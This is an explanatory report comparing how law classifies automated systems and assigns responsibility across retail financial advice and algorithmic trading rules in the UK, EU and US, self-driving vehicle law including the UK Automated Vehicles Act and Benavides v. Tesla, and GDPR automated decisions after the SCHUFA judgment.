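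A company needs FCA authorisation if it carries on a listed activity, such as advising on investments, "by way of business". Regulated advice means a personal recommendation based on someone's circumstances. Guidance gives people information or narrows their options without making a personal recommendation. Only about 9% of UK consumers use traditional regulated advice, and the FCA has been trying to help the rest. Under the "targeted support" regime that began in April, firms can help groups of similar customers without giving individual advice, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026). For example, a pension company could suggest an option to everyone who is about to retire with a similar pot. In March the FCA also consulted on simplifying the suitability rules, according to FF News' *FCA Plans to Help People Get More Financial Advice for Important Decisions* (2026).

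General-purpose chatbots can already be more personal than that. A saver can tell ChatGPT her age, salary, debts and pension and ask what to do with £20,000. Regulated firms told Mills that they aren't allowed to give similar help, while AI companies may have as much influence on her decision without the same duties. EconoTimes' *UK Regulator Urges AI Providers to Clarify Financial Advice Limits* (2026) reports that the FCA considers general-purpose chatbots outside its remit, but that tools built to give financial advice would probably be inside it. Fatchett's *Is the FCA ignoring an obvious breach of the regulatory perimeter?* (2026) argues that this position deserves serious scrutiny, while acknowledging legal complications.

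Fatchett is right to press the point, because under the FCA's position two programs could give the saver identical recommendations, but only one provider would have to make sure the recommendation suited her. She could lose the same money in both cases. However, if the FCA changed its position, a chatbot company that had to assess suitability before each answer might stop discussing investments, and most of its users have no human adviser.

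Many people don't know that they would have no formal route to redress after investment advice from a general-purpose AI tool. Only 40% answered this correctly in a survey for the Mills Review in April. EconoTimes also reports that in October Jessica Rusu, the FCA's chief data, information and intelligence officer, asked AI companies for clear and consistent disclaimers. Disclaimers might correct the misunderstanding, but they wouldn't give savers a route to redress.

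#### From adviser to agent

Mills describes five roles that a person can have as software becomes more independent:

- An *operator* uses AI as a tool, for example to summarise a product's terms.
- A *collaborator* plans with it, perhaps by comparing savings accounts together.
- A *consultant* gives guidance and preferences while the AI takes the lead, for example in drawing up a plan to switch accounts.
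- An *approver* authorises actions that the AI has prepared, such as a transfer.
- An *observer* monitors an AI that acts continuously within agreed limits.

Mills thinks existing rules work well for the operator, collaborator and consultant, but that difficulties start with the approver and grow with the observer. A customer may consent once and then have an agent make thousands of small decisions, some of which cost her money before she notices. Mills writes that an agent's regulatory significance depends on what it may do, how much it decides for itself and where human approval comes in. These three factors describe an agent more usefully than "advice" or "action" alone, though they don't give firms a rule they can apply.

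A fifth of people in the April survey said they would be likely to use the most independent kind of AI, which acts by itself within goals they have set. The FCA equates that share to 11 million UK adults.

Mills recommended that the FCA consider reviewing, within three to six months, how general-purpose models affect retail finance and whether the rules on advice, arranging deals and advertising still fit. In the longer term, Mills wants the FCA to consider asking the government for more powers. The FCA has since taken six of the seven recommendations into its current work. Professional Adviser's *FCA stands firm on not advocating for legislative change on AI* (2026) reports that the FCA doesn't intend to push for new AI legislation, which Sara Woodroffe, the FCA's head of consumer investments, calls a proportionate response. On 24 November the FCA's *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026) set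 out expectations for firms, technology providers and social media platforms that want to offer agents in financial services. O’Hanlon's *FCA emphasises ‘consumer transparency’ in AI expectations* (2026) reports that firms must communicate transparently.

### What the EU counts as algorithmic trading

Software that needs approval is less autonomous on Mills's scale than software that doesn't, but EU trading rules usually put both in the same category.

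MiFID II, the EU's main law on investment services and markets, defines algorithmic trading as trading in which a computer algorithm automatically determines individual order parameters with "limited or no human intervention". These parameters include whether to place the order, its timing, price and quantity, and how to manage it after it reaches the market.

The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) coordinates the national regulators who apply this definition. ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (26 February 2026) excludes software that only tells a trader about an investment opportunity, provided that the execution isn't algorithmic either. It also excludes software that only chooses the venue for an order, confirms it or processes it after the trade. If an algorithm sets anything else about the order, the firm is engaged in algorithmic trading.

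A simple router that only chooses which exchange to send an order to does not count as algorithmic trading. A "smart" router that also changes the order's size or price does, and so does software that breaks a large order into smaller ones. ESMA observes that professional trading without algorithms is now the exception.

ESMA reads the definition of algorithmic trading as covering any order unless people determine all of its parameters. Some firms argue that they don't trade algorithmically because a trader authorises every order before it goes to the exchange. ESMA rejects this argument because the approval doesn't change the fact that an algorithm set the parameters.

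The wording of MiFID II leaves room for dispute. A firm could plausibly argue in court that a trader who reconsiders the price and size of every order has intervened to more than a "limited" extent. But ESMA has a strong practical argument. If approval were enough, any firm could avoid the rules by adding a button that its traders could press hundreds of times an hour. The risk also falls on different people than in medicine, where a doctor who checks a recommendation protects her own patient. An order with a misplaced decimal point can change the price for everyone else in the market, even if a person approved it.

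The briefing isn't binding, but an analysis by the law firm CMS, *ESMA Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU*, advises firms to treat the briefing as a clear statement of what supervisors expect.

### One order under both classifications

Suppose shares in a manufacturer have fallen to about €40 while its competitors' shares haven't moved, and software at an investment firm detects this. The software could send a trader an alert, or it could fill in an order for her to approve. Either way, she buys 5,000 shares at 10:14 a.m. for no more than €40.10 each.

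| Order parameter | After an alert | With a prepared order |
|---|---|---|
| Whether to buy | The trader decides | The software proposes the order and the trader approves it |
| Quantity | The trader types 5,000 | The software fills in 5,000 |
| Maximum price | The trader types €40.10 | The software fills in €40.10 |
| Timing | The trader sends it at 10:14 | The trader clicks "approve" at 10:14 |
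| Venue | A simple router chooses | A simple router chooses |
| Classification | Not algorithmic trading | Algorithmic trading |

The exchange receives identical orders. If the trader changes the price on the prepared order to €40.05 but keeps the quantity, the order still counts as algorithmic trading because the software set one of its parameters. The alert can also lead to algorithmic trading. If she decides to buy 5,000 shares and gives the order to a program that spreads the purchase over an hour, the program determines the timing and size of each smaller order.

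ESMA gives no example of an alert that suggests a price and quantity for the trader to type in herself. Under its reasoning about approval, this would probably count as algorithmic trading too, because the trader is copying the numbers rather than choosing them. A supervisor would find it hard to prove that she copied them, though, because the firm's records might show only that she entered the order by hand.

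Whether using an AI agent counts as algorithmic trading depends on the agent's tools. An agent that reads the news and writes a note to the trader is outside the definition. If the developer gives the same agent a tool that prepares orders, the firm is trading algorithmically, even if the agent is set to ask for permission.

### Tests, limits and the power to halt

The EU standards known as RTS 6 require firms that trade algorithmically to test an algorithm before using it and again after any material change. A change is material if it could alter how the algorithm behaves or the risks it creates. ESMA gives retraining a machine-learning component as an example, and warns that many small recalibrations can add up to a material change that nobody has tested.

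The firm must also test whether its systems can cope with a market panic, using twice the highest volume of messages and trades from the past six months. If its busiest minute produced 40,000 messages, for instance, the system should be able to handle 80,000 in a minute.

Pre-trade controls check each order before it leaves the firm. Price collars reject orders too far from the market price. Other controls limit the value and volume of an order, the number of messages the system can send, and how often a strategy can repeat without a person intervening.

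ESMA divides these controls into hard blocks and soft blocks. A hard block rejects an order, and a trader can't override it on her own or get around it by splitting the order. A soft block, which is recommended but not compulsory, warns her at a lower threshold and lets her continue, preferably only after she re-enters the details. Suppose the firm has a soft block at €300,000 and a hard block at €500,000. The order for 5,000 shares at €40.10 is worth €200,500 and goes through. An order for 10,000 shares would be worth €401,000 and trigger a warning. If the software added a zero to the original order by mistake, the order would be worth about €2 million and the hard block would reject it.

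An algorithm could get past this check by splitting the mistaken order into 50 smaller ones of about €40,000 each. Firms therefore have to apply the limits to both the original "parent" order and its "child" orders, and track the running total.

Once orders are in the market, both the trader in charge and an independent risk team must monitor them in real time. They must be able to cancel orders, withdraw from a market or use a "kill" function that cancels everything outstanding. In ESMA's view, neither the head of the trading desk nor an IT department without the authority to challenge a trader counts as independent.

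Most of these controls don't require anyone to understand how the algorithm reached its decision. A price collar works equally well whether an order comes from a ten-line formula or a language model, which makes it especially useful for AI systems that are hard to test exhaustively. ESMA also requires compliance staff to have a general understanding of the algorithms, and the firm to be able to explain how AI affects their decisions.

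Under general MiFID II requirements, supervisors already expect firms without algorithms to have checks against erroneous orders, though not the full set in RTS 6. ESMA's guidance on these limits grew out of a review that followed the Nordic flash crash of May 2022, which began when a person at Citigroup entered an erroneous trade. Orders set by hand can disrupt a market too, which is an argument for applying the basic limits to every order.

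### Knight Capital and the US market access rule

In the United States, the SEC's market access rule, adopted in 2010, covers brokers that can send orders directly to an exchange or that let their customers do so. These brokers must have controls that reject orders above preset credit or capital limits and orders whose price or size looks wrong. With narrow exceptions, the broker must have direct and exclusive control over these checks, so a customer can't loosen them. The rule treats orders from people and algorithms the same because the checks take place at the gateway, the last point before an order reaches the market.

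Knight Capital, one of the largest traders of US shares, showed why that point matters in the summer of 2012, when it was updating its order router for a new programme at the New York Stock Exchange. A technician mistakenly copied the new code to only seven of the router's eight servers. The eighth still held a function that Knight had stopped using years earlier, and the new code reused the signal that switched that function on.

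When the market opened on 1 August, the eighth server kept sending child orders for parent orders that were already complete. In about 45 minutes, Knight's router turned 212 small customer orders into more than four million trades in 154 stocks, roughly 1,500 a second. Staff made the problem worse by removing the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which started the old function there too. Knight lost more than $460 million and needed an emergency investment to survive.

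No person could have approved those trades one at a time. The customers' orders were ordinary, and a person reviewing them beforehand would have found nothing wrong. The fault occurred after customers placed their orders and before the orders reached the exchange. The SEC found that Knight had no adequate control comparing the orders leaving its router with those entering it. One of Knight's accounts had an internal limit of $2 million, but Knight had not connected it to anything that could stop trading.

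Before the market opened, an internal system at Knight sent staff 97 emails that referred to the error, but they weren't set up as alerts and nobody acted on them. The market access rule was already in force, so the case also illustrates that a rule achieves little if a firm doesn't build the controls. In 2013 Knight agreed to pay $12 million in the SEC's first enforcement case under the rule.

### When one firm's algorithm sends orders to another

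Trading often involves several companies. One may write the algorithm, a second may run it and a third may send the orders to the exchange. ESMA starts from the principle that an investment firm can't hand over its regulatory responsibility by contract.

A firm that buys or rents an algorithm for its own trading is solely responsible for complying with the trading rules. The firm must understand the algorithm well enough to oversee it and be able to suspend it without asking the supplier. If the firm can't check a technical requirement itself, the supplier can promise in the contract to meet it, but the firm remains responsible to the regulator.

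When one firm's algorithm generates an order and another firm executes it, ESMA considers the executing firm to be trading algorithmically too, even if it only passes the order on. If both firms are subject to MiFID II, both must comply with it. If only one is an EU investment firm, that firm is responsible for compliance. For example, a Paris broker that executes orders from an unlicensed Singapore company's algorithm is responsible even though the algorithm isn't its own.

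A separate rule covers direct electronic access, in which a firm lets clients send orders to an exchange using the firm's trading code. The firm must check these orders with controls that only it can change, even if the clients have already checked them. If the client is an investment firm, it has its own duties too.

The trading rules place responsibility on the executing firm, which might know almost nothing about the strategy behind an order. That may seem harsh, and Reed and colleagues worried about exactly this separation of responsibility from control. The rules reduce the problem by choosing a firm that has some control. It may not be able to predict what the other company's algorithm will do, but it can refuse an order, limit the size of the orders it accepts, and shut off the connection.

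### Whether the rules cover a saver's own agent

The EU rules on algorithmic trading apply to investment firms, banks that provide investment services, and certain other trading venue members that don't need a MiFID II licence. They don't apply to a saver who asks an AI agent to buy shares through her broker's app, so she doesn't have to stress test the agent or give it a kill switch, even though it sets the price and quantity of her orders.

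Her broker's position is less certain. ESMA's guidance on chains refers to an algorithm that "another market participant" operates, and its example involves two firms. If a private customer counts as a market participant, a broker that executes her agent's orders would be trading algorithmically. The reason for the rule fits her case well, since the broker is the only supervised company in the chain. But ESMA doesn't mention retail customers, and a broker often can't tell whether a person or an agent is using the app. The rule for clients with direct electronic access would rarely help, because most retail apps don't offer that access. The US rule avoids much of this difficulty because the broker that sends her order to the exchange must check it whether a person or an agent entered it.

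The company that provides the agent might need a licence under the conduct rules. If the agent picks investments and trades with standing permission, the company is arguably managing her money at its own discretion. It would probably reply that it supplies a general tool and that she is the one investing. The FCA's view that general-purpose chatbots are outside its remit gives that reply some support, but an agent that buys funds does much more than a chatbot that explains them. EconoTimes reports that the FCA plans to work with AI companies and other regulators on a framework for agents' identity, authority and accountability, with no deadline so far.

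Checks on price and size would protect the saver against only some mistakes. If her agent put the whole £20,000 into a single risky share at the market price, the order could pass every check, and perhaps no firm would have had a duty to assess whether the share was suitable for her.

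## Vehicles: the law fixes in advance who is driving

Vehicle law assigns the whole task of driving to someone for a stretch of the journey, before anything goes wrong. A financial supervisor can ask who set the price of a single order, but it would not be useful to ask who decided each turn of a steering wheel, because a car on a motorway makes small corrections constantly and no person could approve them one at a time.

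### Who must watch the road

Most regulators and manufacturers borrow their vocabulary from *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), a standard published by the engineering body SAE International. The standard isn't law. It sorts driving features into six levels, which are easiest to understand by asking who must watch the road.

| Level | What the system does | Who must watch the road |
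|---|---|---|
| 0 | Warns the driver or helps for a moment | The person |
| 1 | Steers, or controls speed | The person |
| 2 | Steers and controls speed | The person |
| 3 | Drives in limited conditions until it asks the person to take over | The system, though the person must respond to a request |
| 4 | Drives in limited conditions and never needs the person to take over | The system |
| 5 | Drives in all conditions | The system |

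The "limited conditions" are the system's operational design domain, meaning the roads, speeds and weather in which it is designed to work. A car might drive itself only in slow traffic on a dry motorway. Its owner could stop watching the road in those conditions, but she would be the driver again by the time she reached the exit.

The important boundary lies between levels 2 and 3. A level 2 car and a level 3 car on that motorway could look the same from outside, both steering themselves and keeping their distance from the car in front. But according to a chart from SAE International (2022), the person in the level 2 car must supervise constantly, and steer or brake whenever safety requires it, while the person in the level 3 car has to drive only when the system prompts her to. If both cars drifted out of their lanes, the level 2 driver would have failed at her job, while the person in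 the level 3 car might have been reading, which she was allowed to do.

Automatic emergency braking doesn't change who is driving, even though it can stop a car without anyone's approval. SAE International's definition of driving automation excludes warnings and brief interventions, such as emergency braking or steering a drifting car back into its lane.

### Steering that counts as assistance

A level 2 system steers and brakes, which are actions in any ordinary sense, and a mistake can kill someone within seconds. SAE International nevertheless calls it a driver support feature, and the law generally treats the person as the driver. *SAE revises levels of driving automation* (2021) places Tesla's Autopilot, the best-known example, at level 2.

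In medicine, software that delivers a drug can't use the exemption for advice. But a car can do nearly all the physical work of driving and still count as driver assistance, because the classification depends on who is responsible for the driving.

This arrangement suits manufacturers, who can sell a system that does most of the driving while the customer stays responsible for it. It is also reasonable if the customer is watching, since she can see the road for herself and overrule the car at once. But a better system gives her less reason to watch, and she may not stay alert if it makes a mistake every few months rather than every five minutes.

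### The UK's Automated Vehicles Act

The UK Parliament's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* sets a legal test for who must watch the road in Great Britain. It creates new legal roles for the people and companies involved and sets out when responsibility passes between them.

#### The self-driving test and authorisation

A vehicle passes the self-driving test if its maker intends one of its features to let it travel autonomously, and it can do so safely and legally. A vehicle travels autonomously if equipment controls it and nobody is monitoring it or its surroundings "with a view to immediate intervention". A level 2 car fails the test however well it drives, because its design depends on someone watching.

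The test applies to particular places and circumstances, so a car can pass for motorways but fail for towns. These limits are the legal equivalent of an operational design domain. If satisfied that the test is met, the transport secretary may authorise a single vehicle or a whole type. The authorisation must name each self-driving feature, state where it may operate and how it switches on and off, and specify whether it needs a person in the vehicle who can take over. If a car has several such features, it must be possible to tell which one is on at any time.

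Every authorised vehicle needs an authorised self-driving entity, a company or person with general responsibility for ensuring that the vehicle continues to pass the test. The entity must be reputable, financially sound and competent. The Department for Transport's *Developing the Automated Vehicles Regulatory Framework* (2025), a call for evidence on implementing the Act, explains that financial soundness includes having enough money to update the software throughout the vehicle's life. A public register will identify the entity.

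If the vehicle commits a traffic infraction, the government can suspend or withdraw its authorisation without the entity's consent, so bad driving has consequences for the company that can fix the software.

#### The user-in-charge

Suppose a woman switches on an authorised self-driving feature for motorways that needs a person on board. She stops being an ordinary driver and becomes the user-in-charge, meaning she is in a position to control the vehicle but isn't controlling it. If the car then speeds or cuts across another vehicle, she commits no offence arising from the way it drove.

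The UK Parliament treats the person in the driving seat as the driver for every other purpose, so her other duties still apply. She needs a licence, can't be drunk, and must stay awake and in her seat, but the Department for Transport says she needn't keep her eyes on the road. She may watch a film on the built-in screen, which switches off if she needs to take over, but she may not use her phone.

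Her immunity doesn't cover unpaid tolls or a badly parked car that she chose to leave. She also loses it if she tampers with the equipment to make the feature work where it isn't authorised.

The more difficult exception concerns the request to take over, which the Act calls a transition demand. The government has to set requirements that cover each step:

1. The car signals that it needs her, in a way that any lawful user can perceive, including users with disabilities.
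2. She gets long enough to prepare and take control.
3. The car continues to drive itself safely and legally during that time.
4. A second signal tells her that the time is up.
5. If she hasn't taken over, the car deals with the situation safely, for instance by stopping.

Her immunity ends when the time runs out, even if she hasn't touched the wheel. But she keeps it if an offence happens because the car failed to deal safely with her lack of response.

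She would have to prove in court that she was the user-in-charge at the relevant moment, so the car's records are important. The Law Commissions, whose review led to the Act, recommended that the car record at least when the feature switches on or off, when it issues a transition demand and when it detects a collision.

#### Journeys with nobody in charge

Some vehicles won't need anyone in the driving seat, or may have no driving seat. The Act lets the government license an operator to oversee their journeys, with general responsibility for detecting and responding to problems, while everyone inside is a passenger.

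An operator's control-room staff might help a self-driving car by identifying an object the car can't recognize or suggesting a path around it. The Department for Transport says the driving system should keep final responsibility for how the vehicle drives. The human therefore gives advice and the machine decides whether to act on it, which reverses the usual roles. SAE International draws a similar distinction, classing a driverless vehicle as level 3 if it relies on a remote person to drive and level 4 if it needs only remote assistance.

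#### Selling assistance as self-driving

The division of roles fails if buyers misunderstand which role they have. The Act lets the government reserve certain words and symbols for authorised vehicles, and using one to sell any other vehicle to the public can lead to up to two years in prison. A separate offence covers marketing that is likely to confuse people about whether an unauthorised vehicle can drive itself safely and legally. The law assumes for this purpose that it can't, so a company can't defend itself by showing that its car drives well. It has a defence if it took all reasonable precautions to prevent the confusion.

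Salisbury (2026), in *Tesla Assisted Driving the FSD rebrand aims to unlock Europe*, reports that Tesla has renamed "Full Self-Driving" in Europe to "Tesla Assisted Driving", which could help the system win approval in the EU and the UK. The new name makes it much clearer to buyers that they are still the drivers.

### Safety principles that leave out the handover

The government can't authorise any vehicle until a statement of safety principles takes effect, which requires the approval of both Houses of Parliament. The Department for Transport published a draft on 17 June 2026 in *Automated vehicles* (2026). Its ten principles cover obeying traffic law, controlling the vehicle, anticipating hazards, adapting to the weather, driving predictably, improving safety for everyone, taking care around vulnerable road users, responding to emergency services, staying within the system's design limits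 and suiting local conditions.

The draft requires self-driving vehicles to be as safe as careful and competent human drivers. That standard is higher than that of the average driver, since the average includes people who are drunk, tired or distracted. Some respondents to an earlier consultation still thought it too low for a machine. The department decided against a numerical target, such as cutting collisions by a set percentage, because early deployments in Britain will be too small to show whether a company has met it.

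The draft doesn't cover the handover, when the vehicle returns control to a person. The department says the principles concern whether a vehicle can drive itself, and other rules will deal with the handover. This keeps the drafting tidy, but it postpones the part of the scheme where the person faces the most risk.

The consultation closed on 9 September, and CMS expects full implementation in the second half of 2027. Until then, someone behind the wheel in Britain can't rely on the new immunity. Driverless taxis may arrive sooner under a separate permit scheme. According to the London Assembly Transport Committee's *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026), companies testing in London hoped to carry passengers by the end of the year, but no passenger service had started by October. The government needs the consent of Transport for London, the city's transport authority,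 to grant the permits.

### Germany and the United States

Germany has allowed level 3 driving since 2017. The person who switches the system on is still legally the driver. She may turn her attention away from the road but must stay alert enough to take over. British law will give a person in the same position a new status and an explicit immunity.

Germany's 2021 law allowed vehicles that need no driver within approved operating areas. Each must have a technical supervisor, a person who can switch the vehicle off remotely but doesn't have to watch it constantly. The vehicle drives itself most of the time, but if it gets stuck, perhaps behind a van blocking the lane, it can propose a manoeuvre for the supervisor to approve.

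In the United States, the federal government regulates how manufacturers build vehicles, while the states license drivers and write traffic law. In 2016 the federal road safety agency told Google that, for a car with no human controls, it would treat the self-driving system as the "driver" under certain vehicle standards. The agency also requires companies to report certain crashes, including some that involve level 2 systems.

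California requires a permit to test or deploy vehicles at level 3 and above, but not level 2 systems. Its vehicle code defines the operator of an autonomous vehicle as the person in the driver's seat or, if the seat is empty, whoever causes the technology to engage. That definition makes it awkward to ticket a driverless taxi. Since July 2026, police have been able to issue a notice to the manufacturer when a driverless car breaks a traffic rule.

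### *Benavides v. Tesla*: a jury divides the blame

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S with Autopilot in Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, were standing beside the SUV. She died and he was severely injured (Insurance Journal, 2026).

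Autopilot was a level 2 system under the SAE levels, so McGee had to watch the road, and he wasn't doing so. Tesla argued that he alone was to blame, and that he had overridden the car's speed control by pressing the accelerator. The plaintiffs argued that Tesla had designed Autopilot for controlled-access motorways but let people use it elsewhere, and that its marketing had encouraged drivers to trust the system too much.

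In August 2025 the jury put 33% of the responsibility on Tesla and the rest on McGee. Tesla owes $19.5 million in compensation to Benavides's estate, $23.1 million to Angulo and $200 million in punitive damages, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). In February 2026 Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict.

Tesla has appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, where the case was still pending in August. In July, a business coalition filed a brief supporting Tesla and opposing a duty to adopt safety features that aren't standard in the industry, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026). Florida's attorney general, supported by Alabama and Georgia, also wants the court to throw out the verdict. If the court upholds Tesla's liability, the states want it to cap the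 punitive damages at three times the compensation, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*.

The jury accepted that McGee was mostly responsible but still found that Tesla had contributed. It could do so without deciding that Autopilot was driving, because who was driving doesn't settle every question about a product's design or who pays for harm. A company that classifies its system as assistance gives the customer the job of watching, but it may still be liable for making that job harder than it looked.

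The levels also have a gap, as the plaintiffs' argument about motorways shows. At level 3, a system's operational design domain determines when a person may stop watching. A level 2 system has design limits too, but the driver is supposed to watch everywhere, so a manufacturer may see less need to enforce them. If the car had refused to engage Autopilot on that road, the driver would not have been tempted to rely on it there.

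### The case for one driver at a time

A person can't be driver and passenger at once, because a driver has to look far enough ahead to act before a hazard arrives and a passenger doesn't have to look at all. Someone told to do a bit of both will probably drive badly, particularly if she believes the car is driving too. Assigning the driving to one party removes the excuse that each was relying on the other.

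Fixing in advance who is driving also lets people prepare. The woman on the motorway knows before she starts her film whether she may watch it. The manufacturer knows whether it has to build a car that can cope by itself or one that supports an attentive driver. After a crash, investigators can start with the car's record of whether the feature was on. They don't have to reconstruct how much thought she gave to each of the car's movements, as a court might if a trader claimed to have reconsidered every order that software prepared.

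The British scheme also addresses much of Reed and colleagues' worry about responsibility without control. A person who isn't controlling the car is no longer responsible for how it drives, and a company with access to the software is responsible for keeping it safe. This is better than asking the person to supervise more carefully, which might not work and would take away the main benefit of the product.

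The user-in-charge fits this argument less well than the passenger in a driverless taxi. Like the passenger, she can ignore the road, but she must stay sober, awake and in her seat because she may become the driver at short notice.

### How long it takes to become a driver again

UN Regulation 157, the international rule for automated lane-keeping systems, requires a car that needs a person's help to give at least ten seconds' warning. A car travelling at 110 km/h covers about 300 metres in that time. If the person doesn't respond before the time runs out, the car has to bring itself to a safe stop, whereas office software can often wait hours for help.

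Ten seconds is well above the average time drivers take to respond to a handover request, but some drivers take far longer. A rule that suits a typical driver could leave them in danger. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026), a review of 100 articles on the handover, defines takeover time as the interval between the request and the driver's first conscious steering or braking. In one set of 520 cases it cites, the average was 2.72 seconds, but the averages of individual studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds.

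Touching the brake also doesn't mean that a driver knows what is happening around her. *Updating our understanding of situation awareness in relation to remote operators* (2021), a review, describes an experiment in which people watched videos of a three-lane road and then reproduced the positions of the cars. They needed between 7 and 20 seconds of video to do this, and 20 seconds or more to judge how fast the other cars were moving relative to their own.

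Driving stays unsteady for a while after the car hands control back to the driver. In *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving*, Gruden, Tomažič and Jakus (2024) found in simulator experiments that steering and speed took eight to ten seconds to settle. They also cite three studies in which another team asked drivers to say "stable" once they felt fully in control. Drivers took 11.5, 22.7 and 28.7 seconds on average in those studies.

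*Highly automated driving* (Schnebelen, Mars and colleagues, 2025) uses a simulator scenario that shows how a handover can end in a crash. The car drives itself at 110 km/h while the driver reads a text on a side screen. The vehicle in front changes lanes and reveals a stationary car eight seconds ahead. Two faster cars are coming up in the next lane, and after three seconds the first is in the driver's blind spot. She can slip between them, slow down and wait for both to pass, or brake hard. In the earlier study from which the researchers adapted this scenario, 59% of participants hit another vehicle. The scenario was deliberately demanding, so the figure doesn't estimate how often real handovers fail.

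Some warnings come much later than that. In road tests of two cars, *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* found that the takeover request came about half a second before the car left its lane. A driver who was already watching might have corrected the steering by then, but one waiting for the warning would have had almost no chance to do so.

Liang and colleagues found that the seven seconds of warning common in experiments may be too short for most drivers, but that people may dismiss a very early warning as a false alarm. They favour adjusting the warning time to the driver and the situation, which would require the car to predict how long the driver needs. Some hazards, like the hidden car in the simulator, also appear too late for a long warning.

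The British Act sets no minimum time. The Department for Transport has asked whether there should be one, and notes that a draft UN regulation on automated driving leaves the manufacturer to justify its own figure. A fixed minimum would at least let users know what to expect, though the measurements suggest that ten seconds isn't enough for everyone.

The Act can also disadvantage people who respond quickly. Someone who takes the wheel after three seconds stops being the user-in-charge at that moment, because she is now controlling the car, even if she needs another ten seconds to understand the traffic. The UK Parliament partly addressed this by keeping her immune if an offence results from something the car did earlier, provided that she has since driven as well as a careful and competent driver could "in the circumstances". Courts will have to decide whether those circumstances include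 the fact that she was legally watching a film a few seconds earlier.

Vehicles that never hand control to a passenger avoid the problem. The Department for Transport cites research by Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in the United States. Waymo found that over 56.7 million miles without a human driver, up to January 2025, its vehicles had 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have had. The London Assembly Transport Committee isn't convinced that results from American cities will hold on London's more complicated roads.

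## Automated decisions: a score that people follow can count as the decision

Under vehicle law, there is usually one identifiable driver for each stretch of a journey, but it is harder to say who made a decision about a loan. A credit agency's computer calculates a score, the bank's software compares the score with a cut-off, and a loan officer signs the letter. Laws on automated decisions need a way to determine how much of the result came from the machines, and most base this on what the people involved contributed.

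### Article 22 and the word "solely"

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the EU's main data protection law. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. One of the GDPR's examples is the automatic refusal of an online credit application.

A company may still automate such a decision if it needs to do so for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. When it relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person ask for human intervention, express their point of view and contest the result. It must also give them meaningful information about the logic involved.

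The word "solely" seemed to leave both banks and credit agencies outside the rule. A bank could argue that an employee made the final decision, so a machine hadn't made it alone, and a credit agency could argue that it only supplied a number. Regulators had long warned that token human involvement doesn't count, but that warning was about the bank's employee and didn't cover the company that calculated the score.

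### The SCHUFA judgment

SCHUFA is a private German company that scores how likely people are to repay their debts. A lender refused a loan to a woman known in court as OQ after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA to send her the data it held on her and to erase entries that she said were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but wouldn't reveal the factors it used or their weights, which it considered trade secrets. It added that its clients made the actual decisions.

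The data protection commissioner for the state of Hesse rejected her complaint, and she went to court in Wiesbaden. That court asked the EU's Court of Justice whether calculating a score could itself be an automated decision. On 7 December 2023, the Court of Justice ruled in *OQ v Land Hessen* (case C-634/21) that it could, provided that the lender "draws strongly" on the score.

Article 22 applies when there is a decision, it is solely automated, and it has a legal or similarly significant effect. The Court read "decision" broadly, to include the calculation of a score. That calculation was solely automated because no person takes part in it. The effect was significant because, according to the Wiesbaden court, banks refuse almost every applicant whose score is too low.

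OQ didn't have to show that anyone at the bank had approved her refusal without reviewing it, because the Court treated the decision as made earlier, when SCHUFA's computer produced the score. In the example of the household looking for cheaper electricity, this would be like treating the message "tariff B would save £140" as the switch itself because the householder nearly always clicks.

The judgment also closed a gap that could have left OQ without an explanation from either company. SCHUFA, which had calculated the score, said that it hadn't decided anything, and the bank, which had made the decision, generally wouldn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. Now an agency whose scores largely determine the outcome needs one of the three exceptions and must explain the logic behind them. A later case, involving the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet in Austria, began when a phone company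 refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month. In its February 2025 judgment in that case, the Court added that the explanation must cover the procedure and principles that the agency actually applied to the person's data.

The best argument for the SCHUFA approach is that the advice goes to one person and affects another. An investor can protect her own money by ignoring a bad tip, but a loan officer works for the bank, which loses little by refusing one good customer. The applicant never sees the advice and can't get a second opinion on it, so she gains little from the loan officer's freedom to reject it.

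### Proving that a lender relies on the score

The Court accepted the Wiesbaden court's factual finding of strong reliance on the score. According to a 2023 commentary on the legal blog Verfassungsblog, the Court treated the score as a decision because of that finding. In another case, the applicant might have to prove strong reliance.

Suppose a bank rejects 97 of the 100 applicants with low scores. Its staff may be following the score, or they may have looked at the unpaid bills behind it and reached the same conclusion. Cases where the score conflicts with the rest of the file are more useful, such as an applicant with a low score but a steady income and large savings. If the bank rejects nearly all of those people too, it is relying strongly on the score. An applicant normally can't make this comparison, because the bank holds the files and she sees only her own.

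The agency has a similar problem, because whether its score counts as a decision depends on how the client uses it. It might sell the same score to a bank that rejects everyone below a cut-off and to a shop that treats it as one of six checks. The score is a decision in the first case and probably not in the second. Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* notes that the judgment extends Article 22 to service providers that only generate a score. Such a provider can ask clients how they use the score, limit that use by contract and check a sample of outcomes, but clients have an obvious reason to say that their staff use their own judgement.

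This is a weakness, because the agency's duties depend on what another company does. It is less unfair than it sounds, though, because credit agencies sell scores to lenders who want to rely on them, and should expect lenders to do so. Finding a lawful basis for the scoring is harder. The Wiesbaden court doubted that German law provided one, since the relevant provision covered the use of a score and not its calculation.

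In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 as part of a package of changes to digital law. The change would let a company rely on the contract exception even if a person could have made the decision. The proposal keeps the word "solely", so the question from SCHUFA would remain.

### The UK looks at what the person did

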